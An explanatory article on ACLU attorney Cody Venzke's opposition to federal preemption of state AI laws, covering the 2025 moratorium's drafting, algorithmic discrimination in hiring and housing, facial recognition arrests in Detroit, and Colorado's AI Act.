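# Cody Venzke on AI, civil rights and federal preemption of state AI laws

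## Who is Cody Venzke, and what is the dispute over state AI laws?

Cody Venzke is an American lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national organisation that litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights. He works on consumer privacy, children's privacy, artificial intelligence and how governments use data about people. In 2025 he was one of the ACLU's main voices against federal attempts to stop the states from regulating AI. The first attempt, in a budget bill, was a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The White House and Congress have since made further attempts.

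The dispute is over whether the states or the federal government should write the rules for AI. State legislatures have passed most of the American laws that specifically address AI, and President Trump and some Republicans argue that these laws, and others likely to follow, will hold back innovation and growth (Bedayn, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*). Trump has called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Security Management, *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*) and warned that China will otherwise catch up. Venzke, responding for the ACLU to an earlier White House plan, said that overriding the states "stifles local initiatives to uphold civil rights" and to protect people from biased systems in employment, education, health care and policing.

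### Career

Venzke came to AI through communications law and student privacy. He clerked for two federal judges in Pennsylvania and on the Third Circuit, litigated at an international law firm, and worked as an attorney at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone service and parts of the internet business. He then joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington. Competition Policy International's *Cody Venzke*, a profile from that time, lists him as policy counsel for the center's Student Privacy Project. He later became senior counsel there, covering civic technology as well, and in 2021 and 2022 he wrote about algorithms that schools use on students. According to his ACLU biography, he also co-wrote a legal treatise on education data and, before law school, taught mathematics at a large public high school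 in Houston.

Some of this background shows in his later arguments. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the FCC a part in reviewing state AI laws, and Venzke, who spoke against it for the ACLU, had worked as a lawyer at that agency. The biography also features a February 2025 article attacking Trump's attempt to control state and local funding. Three months later the moratorium reached the House floor, and the Senate then tied it to broadband money, so he was already familiar with the question of what the federal government may demand in exchange for a grant. His pro bono work included representing tenants facing eviction, whose court records can come up when they next apply to rent.

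Venzke was senior policy counsel when he signed his letter asking senators to strike the moratorium. He still held that title on 16 January 2026, when the ACLU (2026) published answers from several of its experts to common questions about AI and rights. By June 2026 his biography listed him as a senior staff attorney in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project and the policy post as a former role. So most of what he has said about state AI laws comes from his time as a policy advocate, when his audience was Congress and the press.

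Jina John now speaks for the ACLU on AI legislation. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Jina John* lists her as senior policy counsel for AI, privacy and technology. She previously investigated companies over online threats for the New York attorney general and worked on AI and privacy bills at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. When two House members released a draft AI bill in June 2026, John said in the ACLU's response that states "must be able to protect their own residents from harm". The organisation's position is much the same as when Venzke spoke for it, but its statements on the 2026 bills are only indirect evidence of his own views.

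### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so courts must apply a federal statute over a conflicting state one. Congress can preempt state law expressly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a given subject. Courts also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state regulation.

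The fight over AI is mostly about express preemption, because there is little federal AI law for a state law to conflict with. In remarks to a lay audience that the ACLU of Maine published, Venzke said Congress was trying to use "a tool called preemption" to stop states from protecting people from AI. The power to expressly preempt state law belongs to Congress, but in December 2025 the White House raised the separate legal question of whether a president can achieve some of the same effect by executive order.

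Some federal laws let states set stricter rules, and others don't. The federal minimum wage works as a floor because states can require employers to pay more, and many do. Federal law on high-risk medical devices works as a ceiling. Once the Food and Drug Administration has approved such a device, states may not add their own safety requirements.

The moratorium fits neither model well. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposed the measure, pointed out in *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) that Congress had overridden state regulation before, in broadcasting, aviation, copyright, product labelling and medical devices, and had each time written federal rules to replace the state ones. It had written almost none for AI, so the moratorium would have blocked state rules and left little in their place. The Brennan Center called this atypical, which is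 fair, but there is a precedent. In 1998 Congress barred the states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax to replace theirs.

Venzke is open to a national AI law. He told News From The States that the ACLU's ultimate goal is federal legislation that gives everyone in the country baseline civil liberties protections where AI is concerned and lets the states build on them. In contrast, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 urged Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to secure a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

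The two sides can both say they want a federal standard and mean nearly opposite things by it. The ACLU's offer is a floor, which would guarantee the public a minimum of protection and let states go further. A company selling one product nationwide could find that unhelpful, because it would still have to track every state with stricter rules. Only a ceiling, which bars states from exceeding the federal rules, would remove that patchwork, but it would protect people only as well as the federal rules themselves do.

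### Two kinds of law, one piece of software

Preemption also depends on which state laws count as laws about AI. Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment, and the landlord uses a tenant-screening program that gathers her credit and court records and returns a score out of 100. She scores 42, below the landlord's cut-off of 60, and receives a short letter rejecting her application. The program is an automated decision system, meaning software whose output replaces or materially influences a human decision. Suppose it also lowers scores for old eviction filings, including those a court threw out, and landlords in her city file against Black tenants far more often than against white tenants. If nothing about her reliability as a tenant justifies the lower score, this is algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system causes or helps cause unjustified different treatment or worse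 outcomes for a legally protected group.

Suppose her state has two statutes. The first is a decades-old civil rights law that forbids housing discrimination based on race or disability. Lawyers call it a generally applicable law because it governs the landlord's conduct whether he decides with software, with a spreadsheet or without any technology. The second is new and applies specifically to automated decision systems. Anyone who sells or uses one for housing must test it for unequal results, tell applicants that a program scored them, and let them correct mistakes in the data.

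The woman may have a claim under the civil rights law, but all she has is a letter that doesn't mention a program or eviction filings, so she would have to guess that she had grounds to sue. Under the newer AI law, the landlord would have to tell her about both. But a landlord could send every notice the AI law requires and still discriminate, and she would then need the civil rights law.

In a January 2026 answer for the ACLU about hiring, Venzke wrote that federal anti-discrimination law applies "whether decisions are made by a human or AI". He also pointed to a growing number of states with laws on how employers and their vendors collect, use and share applicants' data. He said these laws give people more control over their information and make it easier to see whether an automated system is evaluating them. On the same page, his colleague Olga Akselrod explained that the newer laws are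 wanted because a bank or an employer may use AI to evaluate an application before any person reads it, without saying so.

A federal ban on state laws that regulate AI would plainly preempt the second statute. The first never mentions AI, but if the woman used it to challenge her score, the software company could argue that the state was using the statute to regulate its AI system. The argument's success would depend on how the ban was drafted and on its rule of construction, the clause that tells courts how to read it. The moratorium had such a clause, and Venzke's objections to the moratorium were partly about which laws the clause would preserve. The federal Fair Housing Act would still apply, because preemption displaces only state and local law, but the woman could lose any protections her state gives her beyond that Act.

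The scope of a ban can also depend on whom a law regulates. The House draft of June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Read narrowly, this might still let states require the landlord to send a notice, but not require the company that built the model to test it for bias. The ACLU reads the draft as blocking any rules for developers, from privacy to anti-discrimination. Losing the testing requirement would be serious in the apartment example, because the landlord bought the program and probably could not test it properly himself.

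### How the states became the main regulators

Congress has legislated on AI in pieces. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Brennan Center described the act as the first federal law to protect individuals from such AI images. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and a year later the Associated Press reported that it was still stalled.

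The states passed their own laws instead, as they had with earlier technologies. Illinois passed a law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans in 2008, and California passed a general consumer privacy act in 2018. The Brennan Center counted more than 149 state AI laws passed since 2019, in over 40 states and the District of Columbia, including nearly 100 in 2024 alone. It also found that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the 2025 sessions. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figure is usually cited for 2025, counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states that year.

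These numbers come from different tallies and cannot be added together, and a "measure" may be a statute with fines or a resolution that creates a study committee. Many of the laws have little to do with the companies that build AI. Half the states had passed rules on AI in political campaigns, many of them aimed at deceptive deepfakes. The Brennan Center found that most of the main state laws regulate people who misuse AI rather than how developers design it, and concluded that freezing these laws for a decade would do little to reduce the burden on industry.

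That was a reasonable reading in June 2025, but it fits less well now. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June 2026, described laws in California and New York that require developers of large advanced models to write protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. A similar bill in Illinois, which would also make developers hire an independent auditor, had passed almost unanimously and was awaiting the governor's signature. Such rules do apply to the companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws.

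Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies, academics and civic groups, told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Most bills never become law, so the increase shows that states were still interested but is weak evidence of how many new laws resulted.

According to ABC News, state lawmakers had retreated from broader AI bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them as too heavy a burden on the industry. Lawmakers then proposed narrower bills on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risk. The change matters for Venzke in particular because he defends state power over AI mainly as a way to protect civil rights, and states have been retreating on developers' liability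 for bias without Congress requiring it.

### Federal attempts to restrict state AI laws

- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passes a budget bill that contains the ten-year moratorium.
- June 2025: The Senate Commerce Committee rewrites the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.
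- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which addresses state AI laws through federal funding and the FCC.
- 20 November 2025: A draft executive order on state AI laws leaks, at about the time that Congress again fails to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order, under the title "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".
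- 20 March 2026: The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law, which WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release the draft bill covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
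- 14 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

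## What harms does he want AI law to prevent?

Venzke bases his case for state AI laws on systems that already affect people, such as software that ranks job applicants, calculates Medicaid benefits or suggests suspects to the police. He told Albarazi (2024), in *ACLU Atty On How To Protect Civil Liberties In The AI Era*, that headlines about ChatGPT were drawing policymakers' attention to generative AI and deepfakes, while older systems that make decisions about education, benefits and jobs went unaddressed. He also worries about what the federal government could do with AI and the data it already holds. When he testified to Congress in July 2025, he called this the more immediate concern.

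### How a hidden score can discriminate

Hiring is the example he has worked out most fully. *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired* (Akselrod and Venzke, 2023) describes software used at almost every stage of recruitment. It determines who sees a job advertisement, rejects CVs that lack certain keywords, and scores applicants on personality quizzes and video games. Some employers also use it to rate applicants' voices and facial expressions in recorded interviews that a person may never watch.

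Bias can get into such a tool through its data. Many of these tools learn from records of an employer's workforce and past hiring, and look for traits that successful people shared. If the employer has mostly hired white men, some of those traits will just be common among white men. One CV-screening tool linked success to being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Neither makes anyone better at a job, but each can act as a proxy, a trait that tends to accompany a protected characteristic such as sex or race. A tool can therefore mark down women or Black applicants even if it has no data on sex or race.

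Software can discriminate even when its data is accurate. At an ACLU summit in July 2025, ReNika Moore, director of the organisation's racial justice program, described software that allocated money for rebuilding homes after Hurricane Katrina. It awarded more for a house in a mostly white zip code than for an identical house in a mostly Black one (Gross, 2025, *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says*). Moore's point was that the awards would have been unequal even if the market values behind them were all correct. Similarly, a personality test that rewards extroversion for a job that doesn't need it may screen out applicants with autism or depression, even if it measures extroversion accurately.

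Rejected applicants usually learn none of this. Akselrod and Venzke point out that people who don't know how a tool works can't tell whether to ask for a disability accommodation, and that lawyers and agencies struggle to detect hidden discrimination. The ACLU has brought complaints for two applicants who did learn something about how they were assessed. One is an autistic man whose application stalled after an automated assessment asked him questions resembling a clinical test for autism. The other is a deaf Native American woman who says she got no accommodation for a video interview run by AI.

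This evidence shows more about how the bias arises than about how often it does. The 2023 article reports that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use "AI-based and other automated tools" in hiring, but that figure includes simple keyword filters as well as face analysis, and it measures use rather than discrimination. Venzke told Albarazi that studies had shown discriminatory effects, but he named none in the published interview. A biased tool also isn't necessarily worse than the manager it replaces, who may be biased too. A state doesn't need to know the national error rate before it requires testing, since testing is how anyone would find the rate, but it would need the rate to judge whether the requirement is worth the cost to employers.

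Some of his examples from government involve arbitrary decisions rather than discrimination. At the July 2025 summit he cited a system that arbitrarily cut Medicaid benefits in Idaho, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025). He told Albarazi that in some Medicaid cases the ACLU has litigated, state employees had built the formula themselves, with almost no vetting or statistical basis, and gave the people affected no notice or recourse. Such a formula can harm everyone it is applied to, whatever their race or disability, so a ban on discrimination might not help them. They would need a right to an explanation and an appeal. He also said at the summit that a Justice Department system that helps determine which prisoners are eligible for early release disadvantaged racial minorities.

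He had made similar arguments about schools before he joined the ACLU. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), his former employer, cited an August 2021 piece of his when it told the District of Columbia's council about facial recognition that misidentifies Black and disabled students, and about microphones that mistake loud, high-pitched voices for aggression. An unsigned briefing the center published while he worked there described how the International Baccalaureate replaced exams during the pandemic with an algorithm that set students' grades partly by the grades of earlier students (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2021). Later, as an ACLU staff attorney, he went on the podcast Margin of Thought with Priten and discussed schools that deploy AI surveillance without adequate vetting under a 1974 student privacy law.

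### What he told Congress in July 2025

On 16 July 2025, about two weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, Venzke testified to the House Judiciary subcommittee on crime and federal government surveillance. The hearing was about criminals who use AI to commit fraud and extortion and to make sexual images of children. Two of the other three witnesses worked for companies that use AI to track such crime, and one of them urged Congress to fund more AI tools for investigators. Venzke used his five minutes to discuss how Congress and the administration might respond wrongly.

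Venzke first argued that speech keeps its constitutional protection when someone uses AI to make it. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), the transcript of the hearing, the chairman, Andy Biggs, asked him whether a politician has any remedy against a convincing deepfake. Venzke cited a Republican National Committee video that used AI to show President Biden announcing a military draft for Ukraine. He considered the video commentary on public events. When Biggs specified a deepfake made with malice, Venzke agreed that defamation law still applies. He also warned that making platforms search users' messages or weaken encryption would increase government surveillance and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures.

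Venzke wants states to be able to legislate on AI, with courts still free to strike down particular laws. He told the subcommittee that courts had been right to strike down laws against false speech about politicians. On his reading of the First Amendment, courts should also strike down some of the states' rules on AI in political campaigns.

He was more open to new laws on intimate images. He said prosecutors had already used an existing federal statute against people who made AI sexual images of an identifiable child. But he thought criminal law would often need civil penalties alongside it, for instance when high school students circulate fake nude pictures of a classmate. When asked how close the world was to autonomous crime, he talked instead about civil uses of AI. He said AI systems produce scores for loans and housing, and people largely defer to them.

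#### Merged federal databases

Venzke said a more immediate concern was the administration's effort to combine data that federal agencies had held separately. Fingerprints or face scans taken during air travel might become available to other agencies. Law enforcement might search tax records to see who had given money to the ACLU, the NAACP, the National Rifle Association or the Heritage Foundation. AI makes such a collection usable because it could sort through more records than any staff of analysts could read, and could predict who was likely to commit a crime. He asked Congress to block "centralized government dossiers on each of us".

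In his oral testimony, he worded most of this as a warning about what could happen. He also acknowledged that sharing data could improve government in limited circumstances. The ACLU's own summary (2025) was blunter, describing a plan by Trump to create detailed dossiers while feeding the data to "untested, potentially inaccurate AI systems". The security expert Bruce Schneier had raised a similar concern in June, telling Congress that connecting separate stores of data hugely increases the power of whoever holds them. In *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schneier (2025) added that foreign attackers might also exploit the connected data.

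The federal databases are a poor argument for state AI laws, though, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. Only Congress or the federal courts can fix this problem. In a March letter, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) complained that bills to modernise federal privacy law had failed in recent years despite bipartisan support, but placed some hope in the newly introduced Government Surveillance Reform Act.

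#### Facial recognition in Detroit

State and city rules can do much more about local police. The ACLU's main example is Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom Detroit police arrested for a watch shop theft he had not committed. Police had used facial recognition software, which searches a database for faces similar to the one in a picture. Given a still from the shop's security video, it returned Williams's expired driver's licence photo. Detectives did not check where he had been. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate who approved the warrant by leaving facts out of the application. The city had no policy on the technology at the time.

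Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to change its procedures. It also agreed to pay Williams $300,000, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, police may no longer hold a lineup based solely on a facial recognition lead, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The lineup rule matters because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect. A witness is quite likely to choose such a lookalike from a lineup, and police may seem to have a second piece of evidence when the identification only repeats the software's match. Police also cannot seek an arrest warrant based on the software's result alone.

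At the July hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Lucy McBath, described another Detroit case, in which police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although they had not been looking for a pregnant woman. McBath also said that Detroit police had reportedly run 129 facial recognition searches in 2020, all of them on Black people. More than three-quarters of the city's residents are Black, so one would expect most of the searches to be on Black people, but not all of them.

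Venzke answered that the technology raised serious concerns about equal protection, but that he knew of no clear court ruling that its use was unconstitutional. He also thought it might not implicate the Fourth Amendment. That left the matter to Congress, state legislators and city councils, and he wanted them to halt police use entirely, because the software performs poorly on some groups and on grainy or badly lit footage. The Detroit settlement doesn't go nearly that far. It is based on the assumption that police can use the software safely if they treat its results only as leads.

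A letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the Maryland State Police gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The ACLU counted at least six lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches. In most of the known cases, it said, police had been warned about relying on the results but made the arrest anyway. Six is small compared with the number of searches police run, but it includes only people who found out that the software was involved and then sued. Detroit's settlement is stronger than a warning because it forbids particular steps.

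### The safeguards he supports

In February 2025 Akselrod and Venzke criticized the Trump administration for dismantling President Biden's AI protections. Trump had repealed Biden's main executive order on AI within days of taking office and had ordered an overhaul of the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. They defended those rules as ordinary precautions. Agencies had to test whether a system worked and complied with civil rights law, tell the public about it, and appoint officials to oversee it. They also argued that inaccurate systems waste public money, and that the administration was therefore undermining its own goal of efficiency.

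Venzke had told Albarazi a year earlier that he wanted similar principles to govern private companies. Under those principles, an applicant should know that AI is assessing the application, be told the decision, and be able to challenge it or correct false data. A company should examine its system's training data and consult the people the system will affect. If it cannot fix a discriminatory system, it should stop using it.

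Testing a hiring tool for discrimination raises a privacy problem. To find out whether the tool rejects Black or disabled applicants more often, someone has to know which applicants are Black or disabled. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, a law review article on hiring, calls this sort of choice a double bind, in which people must give up personal information to check whether a system treats them fairly.

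Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the closest any state had come to writing his list into law. It applied to "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education and health care. Its main duties were these:

- Developers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, give their customers information about a system's data, limits and risks, and report discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.
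- Companies using a system had to take the same care, run a risk management program, and assess the system's impact every year. Some small businesses were exempt from parts of this.
- People had to receive notice that the system was in use. After an unfavourable decision they were entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

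Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Venzke called the act "imperfect but important" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), and said at the July summit that Colorado could significantly improve it. Neither published remark includes details of how. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, criticized a specific provision, which excluded calculators and spellcheckers unless they became a substantial factor in an important decision. He thought it left businesses guessing about which ordinary software the act covered. The act drew a lawsuit in 2026, and Colorado has replaced it.

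Venzke wants a federal floor that would guarantee such safeguards nationally, but he has not rejected every form of preemption. When McBath asked him what principles should guide a federal law, he recommended the final report of a bipartisan House task force on AI and said that preemption "doesn't need to be all or nothing". When the report was released, he had praised it in an ACLU statement for recognising present harms and had asked Congress to preserve states' authority to build on federal protections.

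### Is existing law enough?

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that algorithmic discrimination needs no special rules because discrimination is already illegal. In *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities* (2022), he opposed a District of Columbia bill that would have required notices and audits and let individuals sue. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made the same argument for the moratorium in May 2025. He said states would keep remedies under civil rights, consumer protection and product defect laws, but Venzke disputed whether the moratorium's text would have preserved them.

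Venzke accepts their premise, as he made clear in his January 2026 answer for the ACLU. But he disputes that anyone can enforce that law without knowing that a machine was involved. The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same argument for the bill that Castro opposed, and said that enforcement had fallen behind partly because the systems were opaque. New rules on notice and testing would mostly produce the evidence needed to enforce the old prohibition.

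Castro has a good answer to this, which is that if people need more information about decisions, the law should require it of every organisation, whether it uses an algorithm or a human process. A prejudiced manager doesn't send a notice either. But an employer can question a manager, while an employer that buys a scoring tool may not know why the tool rejects people, and a vendor can sell the same flawed tool to hundreds of employers. These differences seem a sufficient reason to test software in particular, but a weaker reason to limit notice to software. Venzke could accept a general right to an explanation without giving up anything he cares about. Such a right would cover far more businesses than Colorado's act did.

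Castro's practical objections are also reasonable. The District's bill would have required a notice when a bank blocked a card payment that looked fraudulent, or when an employer turned down someone without a required credential. It would also have made software suppliers audit uses of their products that they might know little about. Colorado avoided some of these problems by covering only important decisions and ruling out private lawsuits, which Castro expected to be frivolous and expensive. Castro also argued that AI can reduce human bias, so rules that discourage its use could leave some applicants worse off. That may be true of a good tool, but an employer would have to test the tool to find out.

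The argument that existing law is enough also depends on someone enforcing that law. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, issued guidance on how employers should check automated hiring tools under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The ACLU (2023) applauded the guidance, which dealt with disparate impact. This occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Software usually discriminates this way, because a program has no intent for a lawyer to prove. By February 2025, Akselrod and Venzke wrote, federal agencies were removing AI guidelines and protections for jobseekers from their websites. In April Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

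Disparate-impact liability survives the order because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and a rejected applicant can still sue. But the applicant has to show that a tool disadvantages a whole group, which one rejection letter can't prove. A federal agency could demand the employer's records and work out the pattern. With the agencies withdrawing, that work is left to the states and to private plaintiffs, who rarely have the data. This makes Castro's advice to rely on existing civil rights law weaker than it was in 2022. It also strengthens the case for testing more than the case for notice, since a person who receives a notice learns only that a program was involved. Under Colorado's act, the attorney general could also have demanded a company's impact assessments, and so had some chance of seeing how the program affected everyone else.

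## Why did he oppose the ten-year moratorium in Congress?

Venzke thought the House had drafted the moratorium so badly that it could block ordinary civil rights and consumer protection laws, which its supporters had promised to leave alone. He also thought Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, however well it drafted the ban. He published the first argument on 23 May 2025, the day after the House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). He made the second in a letter to senators on 30 June.

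### The text the House passed

The moratorium was part of a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. According to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an archived copy of the text, for ten years no state or local government could enforce any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of an automated decision system included any process that used statistics or data analytics to produce a score that materially influenced a human decision, so it would have covered tenant-screening software.

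The rule of construction then exempted some laws. It listed these conditions, with an "and" before the last:

- Purpose: the law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and zoning in a way that helps people adopt it.
- Equal treatment: the law puts no substantive requirement on AI, such as documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposes it too or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on comparable systems that don't use AI.
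- Fees: the law charges no fee and demands no bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats comparable systems alike.

A separate exception preserved any provision to the extent that violating it was a crime.

### His argument about "and"

Venzke started with the word "regulating". *Black's Law Dictionary* defines "regulate" as to control, especially through rules, and he pointed out that a law can control something without singling it out. A speed limit regulates scooters even if it never mentions them. Privacy law, consumer protection law and tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) regulate AI companies in the same way. The moratorium would therefore stop states from enforcing these laws against AI unless the rule of construction exempted them.

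He then turned to the "and" joining the conditions, which ordinarily means that a law must meet all of them. A general civil rights law can meet the equal-treatment and fee conditions, but it fails the purpose condition because legislators passed it to stop discrimination, not to help anyone deploy AI. Venzke concluded that civil rights, privacy and tort laws "may not meet the requirements" for exemption. He thought the exception for criminal penalties was unlikely to help, at least for civil rights and consumer protection laws.

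Neil Chilson understood "regulating" differently. In the collection of comments that Hendrix edited, he wrote that the moratorium's only test is whether a law singles out AI. A fair housing law doesn't, so on his reading the moratorium doesn't cover it and the flaws in the exemption don't matter. His reading of "regulating artificial intelligence" is a natural one, but the drafters also exempted requirements under generally applicable laws, which would have been unnecessary if the moratorium didn't cover them. However, Congress sometimes adds such clauses just to be safe.

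Other supporters were less sure than Chilson. Frazier and Thierer (2025) acknowledged in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the R Street Institute, that the bill did not define "regulating". They said a "key question" was whether the word covered general laws that affect AI only incidentally.

### Testing three laws

The table applies all three conditions to a state fair housing law, Colorado's AI Act and an imagined law that speeds up permits for AI data centres at the usual fee. Venzke didn't test particular statutes this way, so the verdicts are an independent analysis of the House text. They assume that he was right about "regulating", and therefore that each law needs the exemption.

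| Law | Purpose | Equal treatment | Fees | Exempt under "and"? | Exempt under "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair housing law | Fails | Probably meets | Meets | No | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | Fails | Fails | Meets | No | Yes |
| Faster permits for AI data centres | Meets | Meets | Meets | Yes | Yes |

Colorado's act fails the equal-treatment condition because it requires risk programs and impact assessments specifically for AI. It meets the fee condition only because it charges no fee.

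Venzke is right about "and", since it makes the fair housing law lose its exemption. But changing it to "or" wouldn't give the sponsors what they said they wanted either, because few state AI laws charge a fee, so almost all of them, including Colorado's, would be exempt. Frazier and Thierer made this mistake in their guide. They listed the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would let a state enforce its law, but elsewhere they said the moratorium would block rules aimed specifically at AI.

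The House could have achieved what its sponsors described by exempting any law that met either the purpose condition or both of the others. That would have spared the fair housing and permit laws but not Colorado's act. The correction is so simple that the "and" looks like a mistake. Venzke suspected it might be deliberate, because the House had revised other parts of the moratorium and left that word alone. This is weak evidence, since the full House voted eight days after the committee approved its version on 14 May, and the drafters may not have noticed the problem.

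The correction would have left another problem. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out that the equal-treatment condition compares AI with other systems that "provide comparable functions", but much of AI's appeal is that it does things no earlier system could. The comparison is awkward even for tenant screening, because the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that most software for scoring applicants would count as one. That might leave only a paper scorecard to compare an AI system with.

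### Would a court have followed the text?

At a hearing that week, one representative insisted that the moratorium would not apply to generally applicable laws and told critics to "RTFB", short for "read the freaking bill". Venzke replied that courts would follow the bill's plain meaning rather than what its supporters said in a committee hearing.

That is mostly how American courts now work. Frazier and Thierer likewise expected judges to look for Congress's intent primarily in the text. A close precedent is *Pulsifer v. United States*, a 2024 sentencing case in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant had to satisfy every condition in a list joined by "and". But the justices relied on context as well as grammar, and rejected a reading that would have made part of the list redundant. Redundancy also weakens Venzke's reading, because if an exempt law must exist mainly to help AI, the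 words that preserve requirements under generally applicable laws have almost no effect.

A judge who wanted to save the fair housing law would probably find it easier to read "regulating" narrowly than to rewrite the "and". Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it said so clearly, which would favour the narrow reading. Frazier and Thierer conceded that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an express preemption clause.

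State civil rights laws therefore had a reasonable chance of surviving. But until the courts settled the matter, which Brookman thought could take years, any company accused of discriminating with software could have raised the moratorium as a defence. Venzke's argument is more convincing as a warning about that period of uncertainty than as a prediction of how the courts would rule.

His claim that the bill would strike down deepfake laws across the country was weaker. The bill's exception for criminal penalties would have let prosecutors keep enforcing state laws that made deepfakes a crime. States could also have used the exception to get around the moratorium, keeping some of their AI rules by making violations criminal.

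### His case to the Senate

In his letter of 30 June, Venzke (2025) focused on what the public would lose and left out the drafting argument. He wrote that the moratorium would undermine state protections against AI that discriminates in housing, credit, education and employment, and would keep states from dealing with newer problems such as chatbots and data centres. He told senators that the ACLU would count the vote in its ratings of them.

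Venzke also argued that the states' continuing efforts would be an important foundation for an eventual federal law. Congress could see which rules worked before imposing any nationwide. He cited a letter from 17 Republican governors asking the Senate to let states remain "laboratories of democracy". This was useful support for a liberal organisation lobbying a Republican Senate, but the passage he quoted defends the states' power to protect their citizens in general and doesn't mention discrimination. Democrats were also divided. Frazier and Thierer listed Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI Act a year earlier, among the moratorium's proponents.

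Venzke was most concerned that the Senate had tied the moratorium to broadband money. The House had written a flat prohibition. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explained that the Senate Commerce Committee's version of 5 June linked the ten-year period to $500 million of new money for the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD). BEAD is a federal fund of about $42 billion that pays for internet connections in places without adequate service. Venzke said the condition left states in an "untenable position" because they would have to choose between regulating AI and connecting those communities.

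The Senate version was milder in one respect, since a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. Many states could afford to refuse a share of the new $500 million, which averaged $10 million a state, but few could have refused their share of the full $42 billion. Venzke didn't specify in the letter which sum he meant.

### The patchwork argument

The main argument for the moratorium was that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. Thierer warned in May that the AI measures then pending could become "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" and discourage investment and new businesses. He and Frazier later cited bills in New York and Illinois that would each require AI developers to file a different kind of safety report and undergo outside audits. A large company could manage this, but the costs would add up for a small one.

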